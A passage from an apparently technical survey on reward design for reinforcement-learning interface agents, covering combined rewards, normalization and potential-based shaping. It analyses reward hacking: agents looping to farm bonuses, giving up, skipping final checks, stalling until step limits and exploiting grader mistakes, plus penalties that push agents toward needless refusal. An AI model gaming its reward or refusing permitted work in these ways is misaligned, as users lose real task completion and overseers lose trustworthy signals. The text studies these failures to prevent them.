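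Loye and colleagues also compared the full reward with two coarser ones. One applied simple rules about refusals and safe tools, and the other used a single verdict from a safety model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full reward led to a safety score 8 to 10 points higher than either. For one with 14 billion, the lead was only 2 to 3 points. The full reward also used criteria specific to each task, which gave it more information than the other two, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of splitting the reward.

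### Can graders score efficiency and side effects?

Step count is easy to measure, but it doesn't reliably show whether a run was efficient or safe. Measuring these more directly requires a grader that can recognize wasted steps and unwanted changes. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as graders on 1,019 runs from web, phone and desktop tasks. People had labelled every run as a success or failure and rated the successful ones on two further scales.

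The efficiency scale gives 1 for a nearly expert route, 0.5 for some redundancy or trial and error, and 0 for a run that was mostly detours. The alignment scale measures whether the agent kept to what the user wanted. It gives 1 if every action served the task, 0.5 for minor departures with negligible or temporary effects, and 0 for a clear violation with a lasting effect, such as deleting emails that the user only asked it to read.

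The researchers measured how often a grader was right at each level of a scale and averaged the results, so a grader cannot score well by always choosing the most common level.

| What the grader judges | Best grader | Always giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 90.2% | 50% |
| Efficiency (three levels) | 71.4% | 33% |
| Alignment (two levels in the data) | 58.7% | 50% |

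The best graders were useful for scoring efficiency, but for alignment they were barely better than giving every run the same rating. Most graders gave nearly every run the top alignment rating.

Sun and colleagues argue that the graders are better at ranking runs than at assigning levels, which would suit GRPO because it depends on differences within a group. They report that GPT-5.5, the best grader at ranking, scored 66.7% on ranking and averaged 63.5% on assigning levels on the two scales. But guessing gives 50% on ranking, while always giving the same answer gives only about 42% on assigning levels, so these figures do not show that ranking is easier.

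The data also cannot show whether graders recognize serious harm, because annotators found only one clear violation with a lasting effect among 440 successful runs, and Sun and colleagues removed that run from the benchmark as a safety concern. Of the other 439 runs, 380 had full marks for alignment and 59 had 0.5.

Such violations are also too rare to provide much training signal. If one successful run in 440 contains a serious violation, only about 2% of groups with eight successes will include one. In the other groups, a safety component that detects only serious violations gives every run the same score and has no effect on training. For the agent to learn from such a component, developers have to create situations where harm is likely, as Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan did for testing and Kang and colleagues did for training data.

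### Speed against checking

After saving the new price, a careful agent might reload the product's page to check that the change was saved. If this takes two actions, the efficiency factor with $\lambda = 0.02$ lowers the reward for success by about 4%. If we ignore the penalty for failure, the check is worthwhile on average if it raises the success rate from 90% to at least 93.7%.

GRPO can penalize the same check much more heavily. If all eight runs succeed and only one includes the check, dividing by the standard deviation gives that run an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. These values stay the same however small $\lambda$ is, as long as clipping does not remove the difference. Groups in which every run succeeds become more common as the agent improves, so the pressure to skip checks can grow during training. Agents already tend to skip the final check on the long workflows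 of OSWorld 2.0.

The upper limit $\alpha_{\max}$ in *MobileGUI-RL*'s formula is one way to protect such checks. With $\lambda = 0.02$, a limit of 0.74 would give every successful run of up to 15 actions the same reward. The agent could then check its work on a twelve-action task without losing reward, but would still be penalized for a long detour. The right limit depends on the task, so a designer would need to estimate how many steps each task requires.

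### Persistence, caution and completion

A penalty for early exits can conflict with honest reporting. If the login page blocks the agent after six actions and it stops to tell the user, the illustrative reward used earlier gives it −0.38. If it clicks around until the step limit, it gets 0. Rosset and colleagues' process score would instead give full marks for the clear report. *MobileGUI-RL* reduces the problem in training by first simulating an attempt at each task and removing those that look unsolvable, but an agent working for real users will still meet tasks it cannot finish.

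Safety rewards can create the opposite problem by teaching the agent to stop too readily. When Kang and colleagues replaced their hazard runs with more refusals, success on OSWorld was 6.5 points lower than with all three kinds of run, and harm avoidance was about the same. Showing the agent how to continue safely seems to keep it more useful than showing it more occasions to stop.

Blocking dangerous actions from outside the agent does not resolve this conflict either. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan added a second model that reviewed each action before the agent carried it out. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, but safe completions stayed at 28, so the net effect was to turn two unsafe successes into failures.

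## Combining several rewards into one training signal

A designer may score success, safety and efficiency separately, but the training update still requires a single advantage for each action. Finer rewards help only if the differences between them still affect that advantage. The designer usually takes a weighted sum of the rewards, and GRPO compares the totals within the group.

### What a weighted sum hides

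Suppose success and safety are worth one point each. A run that succeeds in changing the price but logs in with a colleague's password gets 1 point, and so does a run that fails without doing anything unsafe. Because the totals are equal, GRPO gives both runs the same advantage. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, a method for training models to caption images, prove that if the other runs in the group stay fixed, a run's advantage depends only on the total of its rewards. Changing the weights changes which combinations of rewards tie but cannot prevent ties.

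The sum also favours components that vary a lot. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that in a large group with uncorrelated components, the correlation between component $k$ and the advantage is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_k, \hat A) = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the component's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is that of the total. If the standard deviations are 0.5 for success, 0.33 for safety and 0.05 for efficiency, the correlations are 0.83, 0.55 and 0.08. Efficiency then has almost no influence, even though all three weights are 1.

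Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered the accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. One output scored 0.99 for readability even though it was a simple English sentence with no Japanese in it. A judge model rated the trained model's output better than the original model's only 35.6% of the time. Normalizing each reward separately raised this to 68.8%.

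### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, propose almost the same method. For each component, GDPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, and only then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

A second normalization, over the whole training batch, stops the advantages from growing as designers add components. Ichihara and colleagues leave out this step.

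The simplest example has two runs and two rewards, each 0 or 1. The table leaves out the batch step.

| Totals of the two runs | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Equal totals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$. The formula given earlier would make them 1 and 2 instead of 0.71 and 1.41. GRPO gives a run the same advantage whether it scores higher on one reward or on both, while GDPO doubles the advantage when it scores higher on both.

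GDPO still leaves some ties. If one of two runs earns only the success reward and the other earns only the safety reward, the two components cancel and both runs have an advantage of 0. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO gives nonzero advantages when three runs score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. This is true for each reward separately, but with equal weights each run's two advantages sum to 0.

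The formula explains why. GDPO still computes a weighted sum, but the effective weight of each component is $w_k/\sigma_k$, which changes from group to group. Suppose that one of eight runs succeeds safely, one succeeds unsafely and six fail safely. Using the standard deviation from earlier sections, the advantages are:

| Run | GRPO on the sum | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | +2.65 | +2.11 |
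| Unsafe success | −0.38 | −0.91 |
| Safe failure | −0.38 | −0.20 |

Separate normalization penalizes the unsafe success most because it is the only unsafe run in the group. If six runs succeeded unsafely and one failed safely, the safe failure would get −0.91 and each unsafe success would get −0.20. The rarity of a result can therefore override the designer's priorities.

### Results on tool calling, mathematics and code

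Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of text task, none involving an interface agent. In tool calling, the model earned up to 3 points for the right call and 1 for the right format. In mathematics, it earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The coding rewards covered passed tests, length and, in some experiments, the absence of bugs. The table shows some of the results.

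| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Second measure, GRPO | Second measure, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% correct format | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, 3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% correct format | 82.2% |
| AIME mathematics, 1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% too long | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, 7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% too long | 0.2% |
| CodeContests, 7B, two rewards | 63.2% | 65.8% | 14.2% too long | 14.3% |
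| CodeContests, 7B, three rewards | 65.6% | 65.6% | 19.3% too long | 15.8% |

For code, accuracy means the share of tests passed. With three rewards, GDPO also reduced the share of CodeContests programs with bugs from 3.9% to 2.5%.

The tool-calling figures are the most reliable because they average five training runs. Across three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons, with higher accuracy in ten and lower accuracy in four. On AIME, though, both methods shortened answers but lowered accuracy from the untrained models' scores of 29.8% and 55.4%.

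A simpler change is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. This also distinguishes a run that is ahead by one reward from a run that is ahead by two. With this change, however, the smaller tool-calling model never learned the format, scoring 0% on it, possibly because the correctness score has a wider range. When all runs in a group have the same correctness score, division enlarges a small difference in format score, and without division that difference stays small.

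### Why the easy reward wins

In the mathematics experiments, the models learned to keep their answers short within about 100 updates, while their accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it.

With GRPO, normalization is part of the explanation. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight on the length reward. Hard tasks produce many such groups early in training. GDPO preserves the weight, but a small weight may only slow the shift toward shorter answers. The correctness reward doesn't counter this shift until shortening reduces the number of correct answers, which are rare at first. An interface agent could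 similarly learn to save steps by giving up.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to give the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A short answer then earns the length reward only if it is correct.

| Length reward for the 7B model | AIME accuracy, GRPO | Too long, GRPO | AIME accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GDPO |
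|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Correct short answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the condition in place, GDPO beat the untrained model's 55.4%. The weights also worked as intended, since lowering the weight on length steadily produced more long answers. The drawback is that a group of wrong answers scores zero on both rewards, so it again provides no training signal.

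A reward can also be conditional on something other than correctness. Ye and colleagues reward a caption's fluency only if its length is within a set range relative to a reference caption. They prefer this to a gradual length penalty, which can pull the model towards the reference length before it has explored other options.

### Sum, product, threshold or strict priority

The table applies four rules to four attempts at the price change. Efficiency is 12 divided by the number of actions, capped at 1. The threshold rule gives points for safety and efficiency only if the run succeeds. The priority rule ranks safety first, then success, then efficiency, by making them worth 4, 2 and 1 points.

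| Run | Success | Safety | Efficiency | Sum | Product | Threshold | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe success in 40 actions | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| B: unsafe success in 12 actions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| C: gives up safely after 3 actions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| D: unsafe failure in 24 actions | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

All four rules rank run A first, but they disagree about the rest:

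- The sum ties the unsafe success with giving up. If safety were worth half a point, the unsafe success would beat run A by 2.0 to 1.8.
- The product rewards only run A, so it cannot distinguish giving up from causing harm.
- The threshold stops the agent from earning points by giving up, but the unsafe success still scores almost as much as the safe one.
- The priority rule prefers giving up to succeeding unsafely.

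Normalizing the three components separately and adding them with equal weights changes which run scores highest. Run A, the safe success, gets +0.70, runs B and C get +0.97 each, and run D gets −2.65. Run A now scores below B and C because efficiency has as much influence as success or safety. Separate normalization therefore does not replace a condition on the efficiency reward.

*MobileGUI-RL*'s efficiency factor and SCOPE's safety condition both use products. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, tested a product on agents that search the web through text tools. Their reward multiplies correctness (0 or 1) by a score for few tool calls and another for short text. If $\delta$ is a run's excess over the most economical successful run in its group, as a fraction of that run's cost, the score is

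$$r = \frac{2e^{-\delta}}{e^{-\delta} + 1}.$$

A run with twice the minimum number of calls gets 0.54. The table shows the results for a 30-billion-parameter model on two tests.

| Training | GAIA accuracy | Tool rounds | BrowseComp accuracy | Tool rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.5% | 24.5 | 30.9% | 65.5 |
| Full product | 69.9% | 20.1 | 32.8% | 47.2 |
| Without the correctness factor | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.7% | 0.2 |
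| Without the adaptive efficiency scores | 64.1% | 25.4 | 33.9% | 74.1 |

Without the correctness factor, the agent learned to answer immediately and almost never searched. With it, the agent made fewer tool calls, and its accuracy was about the same or higher. However, if one run answers correctly without any tool, the minimum is zero, and every successful run that used a tool gets almost no reward. An interface agent would avoid this problem if its formula counted actions, since it has to take at least one.

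Researchers have tested strict priority in other fields. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) describes a robot planner whose reward ranks safety first, then meeting each action's preconditions, then reaching the goal. Any plan that breaks a safety rule scores below any plan that fails for a less serious reason. Among plans with the same kind of failure, those that get further before the first error score higher, so the planner still gets a training signal when every plan fails.

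Such a rule is easy to write incorrectly. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to propose scientific ideas, uses five primary and four secondary criteria. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine. As printed, the formula therefore gives 7 to an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria but only 5 to one that meets all five primary criteria, which reverses the intended priority.

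### A reward for the run and one for each step

Combining rewards for whole runs with rewards for steps raises another choice, which is what to compare each step with. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent trained on hundreds of real devices. A model judges each run and rates every step +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it led the task off course. The advantage of step $t$ in run $i$ is

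$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ come from all runs of the task, but $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ come only from the steps of run $i$.

Normalizing within one run can distort the step ratings. In a run with 11 necessary steps and one useless click, the click gets −3.32 before multiplication by $\lambda$. A harmful click in its place would get the same value. In a run with 12 necessary steps and 28 useless clicks, each useless click gets only −0.65. The penalty for a useless click therefore grows as the share of useless clicks in the run shrinks. Shang and colleagues instead normalize over the steps of all the runs in a group, so the same step score gets the same process advantage in every run of that group.

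The BlueLM run reward is itself an equally weighted sum:

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{done}}}{N_{\text{nec}}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{nec}}}{T}.$$

$N_{\text{nec}}$ is the number of necessary subgoals, $N_{\text{done}}$ is the number the agent reached, and $T$ is the number of steps. For the price change, which has four subgoals, a perfect run of twelve steps earns 0.67. An agent that stops after one step without reaching any subgoal earns 2, because the printed formula doesn't cap the efficiency term. If that term were capped at 1, the agent would still earn 0.5. Giving the efficiency term only to successful runs would solve the problem.

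### Fading a helper reward

A designer may want to reward milestones or good steps only while the agent is learning to succeed. The designer can then multiply this helper reward by a weight $w(t)$ that shrinks during training, so that the outcome reward eventually determines the update.

Whether this works depends on when the designer applies the weight $w(t)$. If the weighted rewards are added before normalization, as in ADMIRE, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels $w(t)$ in groups where every run fails. Normalizing each reward before weighting it avoids this, so halving $w(t)$ halves the helper reward's contribution in every group.

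Fading the helper reward too early brings back the silent groups it was meant to fix. The timing of the fade should therefore depend on how often the agent succeeds, not only on the number of updates. A designer can also raise a reward's weight over time. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about images and gradually increases the weight of a reward based on a graph of relevant facts, after normalizing that reward separately.

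### Components that barely vary

Suppose a safety grader gives seven runs 0.80 and one run 0.81, and the difference is only noise. Normalizing each reward separately gives the eighth run a safety advantage of +2.65, the same as the success advantage of a lone success among eight runs. Wang and colleagues prove in *RAGEN-2* that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the minimum error in the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, other things being equal.

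When all runs in a group succeed or all fail, only the noisy component of a weighted sum varies, so normalization amplifies the noise. In mixed groups, the difference between success and failure is much larger than the noise. Normalizing each component separately amplifies the noise in both cases. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* points out that a weighted sum can also amplify noise when two components trade off against each other. If faster runs are less safe, for example, the totals may be almost equal, and GRPO then divides by a standard deviation close to zero.

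Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero when a component's scores are all identical. But a constant of one millionth would barely affect the 0.80 and 0.81 scores. To suppress that noise, a designer would have to set a minimum standard deviation larger than the grader's usual error, or leave the component out of groups where it barely varies.

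The most direct evidence against separate normalization comes from *What Broke & Why*, which describes a text-search agent whose reward had five components: correctness, use of evidence, cost, redundancy and a penalty for certain actions. Four versions with separate normalization did worse than a single reward that made the other components depend on correctness. The book attributes this to correlations between the components, since runs that search well also tend to cost more. Dilution is another possible cause. Under Ichihara and colleagues' theorem, if the five components are uncorrelated and equally weighted, correctness has a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage. But one version crashed and another ran out of memory, so the four failures are weaker evidence than the book suggests.

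### Tests on interface agents

Tests on interface agents have mostly varied the reward weights or the training algorithm. *GUI-Eyes* (2026) describes an agent that can use visual tools before it clicks, and compares several weightings of the rewards for accuracy, tool use and format. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 worked best, giving 44.8% accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. That score is probably slightly too high, because the paper compared the weights on the same test.

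*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* compares GRPO with REINFORCE++, which normalizes over the whole training batch instead of within each task's group. REINFORCE++ performed substantially worse on phone tasks with sparse, nearly binary rewards. But REINFORCE++ also differs from GRPO in other ways, and the experiment did not normalize the reward components separately, so the result provides little evidence about GDPO. A direct test would train the same interface agent on the same reward components and change only the rule that combines them.

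## When extra reward terms change the goal

A reward can teach the wrong behaviour even if the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose a designer tries to help the agent with the price change by adding 0.3 points each time the agent opens the product's page, where it can edit the price. Completing the task still earns 1 point. A run can last up to 25 actions and starts with the product's name already typed into the search box, so the agent can open the page with its second action. It can then earn another 0.3 points with two more actions, by going back to the search results and opening the page again.

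| Run | Times the page opens | Task done? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the task directly, in 8 actions | 1 | Yes | 1.3 |
| Loop until the step limit | 12 | No | 3.6 |
| Loop first, then finish the task | 9 | Yes | 3.7 |

The run with the highest possible reward completes the task, but only after 16 wasted actions. Instead of finishing, the agent could open the page three more times and earn 0.9, so an agent whose edits succeed less than 90% of the time earns more by never attempting the edit. The grader counted every opening correctly, but the reward is mis-specified, which means that the behaviour with the highest reward is not what the designer wants.

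The problem of extra reward terms changing the goal is older than interface agents. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a learner that must ride a bicycle to a goal and gets extra reward for staying balanced. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a kind of bonus that avoids such loops. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds a bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

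$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Researchers have proved that adding a potential-based bonus to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. They have also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the reward, could make a worse policy optimal, and that the designer needs to know more about the environment to rule this out.

In the shop, suppose the product's page has a potential of 0.3 and every other screen has a potential of 0. Without discounting, opening the page gives a reward of 0.3 and leaving it gives −0.3, so the loop earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.95$, opening the page gives 0.285. The −0.3 for leaving comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.285 and the two still cancel.

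The same cancellation happens over a whole run. Each potential enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the final potential is zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent cannot influence. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this condition on the final state comes from later work, not the original theorem. The condition matters for tasks that end, because without it an agent that stops on the product's page keeps its 0.3 points. If saving leads to a different page, stopping early is then better than any attempt with less than a 30% chance of success. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) nevertheless keeps the final potential, giving up the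 guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed.

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the agent will learn it efficiently. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) works through an example from a navigation task in which both the goal and lava end the run. The potential is the negative of the remaining distance divided by the starting distance. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns a bonus of 0.5, because the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0, while a step forward earns at most 0.12. The bonuses add up to the same discounted total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, but an algorithm that relies mainly on immediate rewards could still learn to step into the lava.

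Similarly, in the shop, if the potential is the negative of the share of milestones still missing, an agent that quits on the home page immediately earns 1 point, while reaching each milestone earns it only 0.25.

### Why GRPO cancels the bonuses too

All runs in a GRPO group start from the same state, so without discounting and with zero potential at the end, the bonuses in every run add up to the same constant, $-\Phi(s_0)$. This constant does not affect the group's standard deviation, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Even a perfect potential therefore has no effect on a run-level advantage, and if all runs in a group earn the same success reward, their advantages remain zero.

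A small mistake with the discount can make matters worse. If the designer includes $\gamma$ in the bonus but adds up the rewards without discounting, the total is

$$-\Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

If the potential starts at 0 and rises as the agent reaches milestones, each step after a milestone slightly lowers the run's score. When every run in a group fails, a run that never left the home page therefore scores higher than one that reached a milestone by editing the price. GRPO enlarges this difference when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

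The bonuses can help only where the algorithm gives credit to separate steps, and even then not always. If an action's credit is the total reward from that step onwards, the bonuses change it by $-\Phi(s_t)$, which depends on the agent's state and not on the action it took. GiGPO compares actions taken in the same state, so this term cancels as well. Bahrpeyma explains that for a simple learner with a table of value estimates, the bonuses work like starting those estimates at $\Phi$ instead of 0. A critic may benefit in a similar way, but GRPO has no value estimates to improve.

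Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, deliberately keep the final potential. They train agents that work through a command line on long tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged retail database. After each turn, a program compares the agent's files with the correct intermediate results and computes a progress score $\Phi$ between 0 and 1. The reward for a run is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{success}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T).$$

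An agent that repeatedly does and undoes the same work still gains nothing, because undoing the work subtracts as much reward as doing it added. But failed runs can now receive different scores. In a test with 24 groups of eight runs, no run earned the success reward, yet the progress scores varied within every group.

The progress reward changes the goal slightly. A successful run earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, but an agent that succeeds less often can still earn more on average. Suppose one agent completes the price change in 45% of its runs and stops just before saving in the rest, with a progress score of 0.75. Its average reward is 0.67. Another agent succeeds in 50% of its runs but never leaves the home page in the others, so its average is only 0.63. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues prove that the less successful agent can earn more only if the success rates differ by less than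 20 percentage points.

In *PGPO*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead use differences in potential as a separate advantage for each step. The potential of a state is the average return of all visits to it within the group. In the eight attempts at the price change, four runs find the right product, and two of those succeed. If we treat the search as one action and ignore discounting, GiGPO gives the search an advantage of −0.58 in all six failed runs. With the new method, finding the product raises the potential from 0.25 to 0.50, while missing it lowers the potential to 0. The additional advantage is therefore +1 for finding the product, even in runs that later fail, and −1 for missing it. The method gets its information from successful runs, so it cannot help if there are none. Zheng, Sun and colleagues do not claim that it preserves the best policy.

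### A difference that still went wrong

A reward can look like a difference of potentials without being covered by the theorem. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) asked language-model agents to predict features of their next observation, such as their location. Each step earned a bonus of 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy, while completing an ALFWorld task earned 10 points. The bonuses could total at most 0.1 over a run.

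All eleven training runs that combined the bonus for predicting observations with GRPO's usual normalization collapsed. On ALFWorld, the agents learned to predict their observations almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Cutting the bonus's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help. When every attempt at a task fails, only the bonus differs between attempts, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. Without that division, the agents performed about as well as agents trained without the bonus.

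The theorem does not apply because the potential scored the agent's own predictions. An agent could raise it by staying where nothing surprising happens, without making progress on the task. The normalization was also applied to each step's reward, before the rewards could cancel over the run. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues likewise use the progress score to determine the update when every run fails, and argue that this is safe only because their score measures true progress.

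### Which interface rewards have this form?

Shang and colleagues divide process rewards for interface agents into those that judge steps within a fixed window and those based on milestones. Most rewards of either kind are not differences of potentials.

| Reward | What earns points | Difference of potentials? | Can repeating a step earn more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgRM | An increase in predicted progress | Yes, but the run keeps its final progress | No, if the predictions are right |
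| ADMIRE | Each milestone once, plus a base reward at every step of a failed run | No | Only through the base reward |
| StainFlow | Relevant items on the screen, plus confirmed milestones | No | Yes |
| GUI-Shepherd | Each action that the grader approves | No | Yes, if the grader approves it again |
| MobileGUI-RL | Success, adjusted for the length of the run | No | No |

*ProgRM* comes closest to guaranteeing that the best policy stays the same. Like the reward in *Tev*, its reward keeps an agent from gaining by repeating a loop, but it does not provide that guarantee. GUI-Shepherd's grader is given only the current screen, so it may reward opening the product's page every time the agent returns to that screen. The agent can then gain by opening the page and going back repeatedly, unless the penalty for going back is at least as large as the reward for opening the page.

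Rewards that compare a single action with a recorded one, such as those in *GUI-R1* and *HiconAgent*, are not differences of potentials either, but loops are not a danger because each training example ends after one action.

### When is a simplified reward safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a policy by one reward can make it worse by another. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the proxy used in training. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

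$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form an unhackable pair if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. This is a property of the two rewards, so it does not depend on how well a grader measures them.

Suppose the user values the right price at 1 point and intact discount rules at 0.5, but the training reward covers only the price. If each policy always produces the same result, the training reward is unhackable with respect to the user's values. It never scores a worse result above a better one, because the discounts matter less than the price.

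That safety disappears when results are uncertain. An agent that sets the right price in 90% of runs and never damages a discount is worth 1.40 to the user. An agent that sets the right price in 91% of runs but deletes a discount in half of them is worth only 1.16, yet it earns more proxy reward because the proxy doesn't count discounts. A higher proxy reward can therefore come with a small gain in success and a large loss in something the reward leaves out.

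Skalse and colleagues prove that proxy rewards are normally hackable, meaning that a change in policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. If two policies earn the same proxy reward but one has a higher true reward, a tiny change in their action probabilities can give the worse one a higher proxy reward while its true reward stays lower. For any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, some simpler or different proxy is still unhackable.

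The stricter result applies to interface agents because a language model samples its actions from a probability distribution. A reward that simplifies what the user wants cannot pass the test. Potential-based bonuses pass when the theorem's conditions hold, because they leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

But a pair fails this test even if the two policies differ by a negligible amount or training would never produce them. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues trained agents on deliberately imperfect rewards and found hacking in five of nine settings.

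### Common mistakes in interface rewards

Extra reward terms can reward activity that doesn't advance the goal. The loop in the shop is one example. In another, from the Brown slides, a football-playing robot gets points for reaching the ball and may learn to touch it rather than score. In StainFlow, Hao and colleagues also reward steps that keep the relevant items on the screen without achieving anything new. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) includes a model's judgement of fluency and reasoning quality in the reward, so an agent can also earn points for explaining a wrong action well.

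A reward for short runs can teach the agent to skip the final check of its work, as the calculation for MobileGUI-RL showed. A discount can have the same effect without an efficiency term. With $\gamma = 0.95$, as in GiGPO, two extra actions to check the saved price reduce the return from success by almost 10%. For an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time, checking raises the expected return only if it lifts the success rate above 99.7%.

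**Penalties that make inaction attractive.** Suppose success earns 1 point, a wrong change costs $c$ points, and refusing earns 0. An agent with a probability $p$ of success gains from trying only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 1, the agent should refuse whenever its chance of success is below 50%. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 80%. The higher threshold may be right for an action that could delete a customer's data, but it would be excessive for a search that the agent can easily repeat. An agent early in training that succeeds in 25% of its attempts would learn to refuse even with a penalty of 0.5, and would then get no more practice.

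Stalling has a similar cause. If an agent loses points for a wrong result only when it declares the task finished, it does better when unsure by clicking around until the step limit. Giving every kind of failure the same penalty removes this incentive, but also the distinction between an honest refusal and a harmful mistake. GRPO's normalization then produces the same advantages as the original reward of 1 or 0.

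Rewards based on recorded actions can penalize valid alternatives. In *HiconAgent*, for example, Zhou and colleagues require a scroll to go in the recorded direction. Hao and colleagues argue that checking whether a step is correct is not enough, because its value depends on later states and other possible paths. The reward in *Tev* avoids the problem by scoring the state of the files, so two runs that end with the same files earn the same reward, whatever order the agent worked in.

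Designers can catch some of these mistakes before training. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues test every task with 14 ways of gaming the reward, such as submitting an empty file or copying the input, and accept the task only if all 14 score zero. For the price change, a designer could calculate the reward for looping, refusing, quitting immediately and running out of steps, then compare each with the reward for an ordinary success.

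### A success test is also a proxy

A single reward for success also leaves things out, as the unsafe successes in OSGuard showed. Hu and colleagues caution in their survey that rewards based on observable evidence, such as form states or executable checks, may still be incomplete or open to gaming. Skalse and colleagues apply their theorem to this case too. A reward for a narrow task is a proxy for everything else that people value, so it is hackable in their sense.

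Potential-based bonuses preserve the original goal, including such omissions. Suppose a designer lowers the potential by 1 when the agent deletes a discount rule. The agent loses a point but regains it at the end of the run, because the potential must return to zero. To prevent the deletion, a penalty must remain in the total and change which policy is best.

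## Grader errors and how training exploits them

Even a perfectly measured reward can favour the wrong behaviour, as the loop through the product's page showed. Real graders also make mistakes, and training can teach an agent to repeat the actions that graders wrongly reward. If a grader confuses a "Save draft" button with "Save", an agent that clicks "Save draft" earns full reward even though the price in the shop hasn't changed.

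### How often graders are wrong

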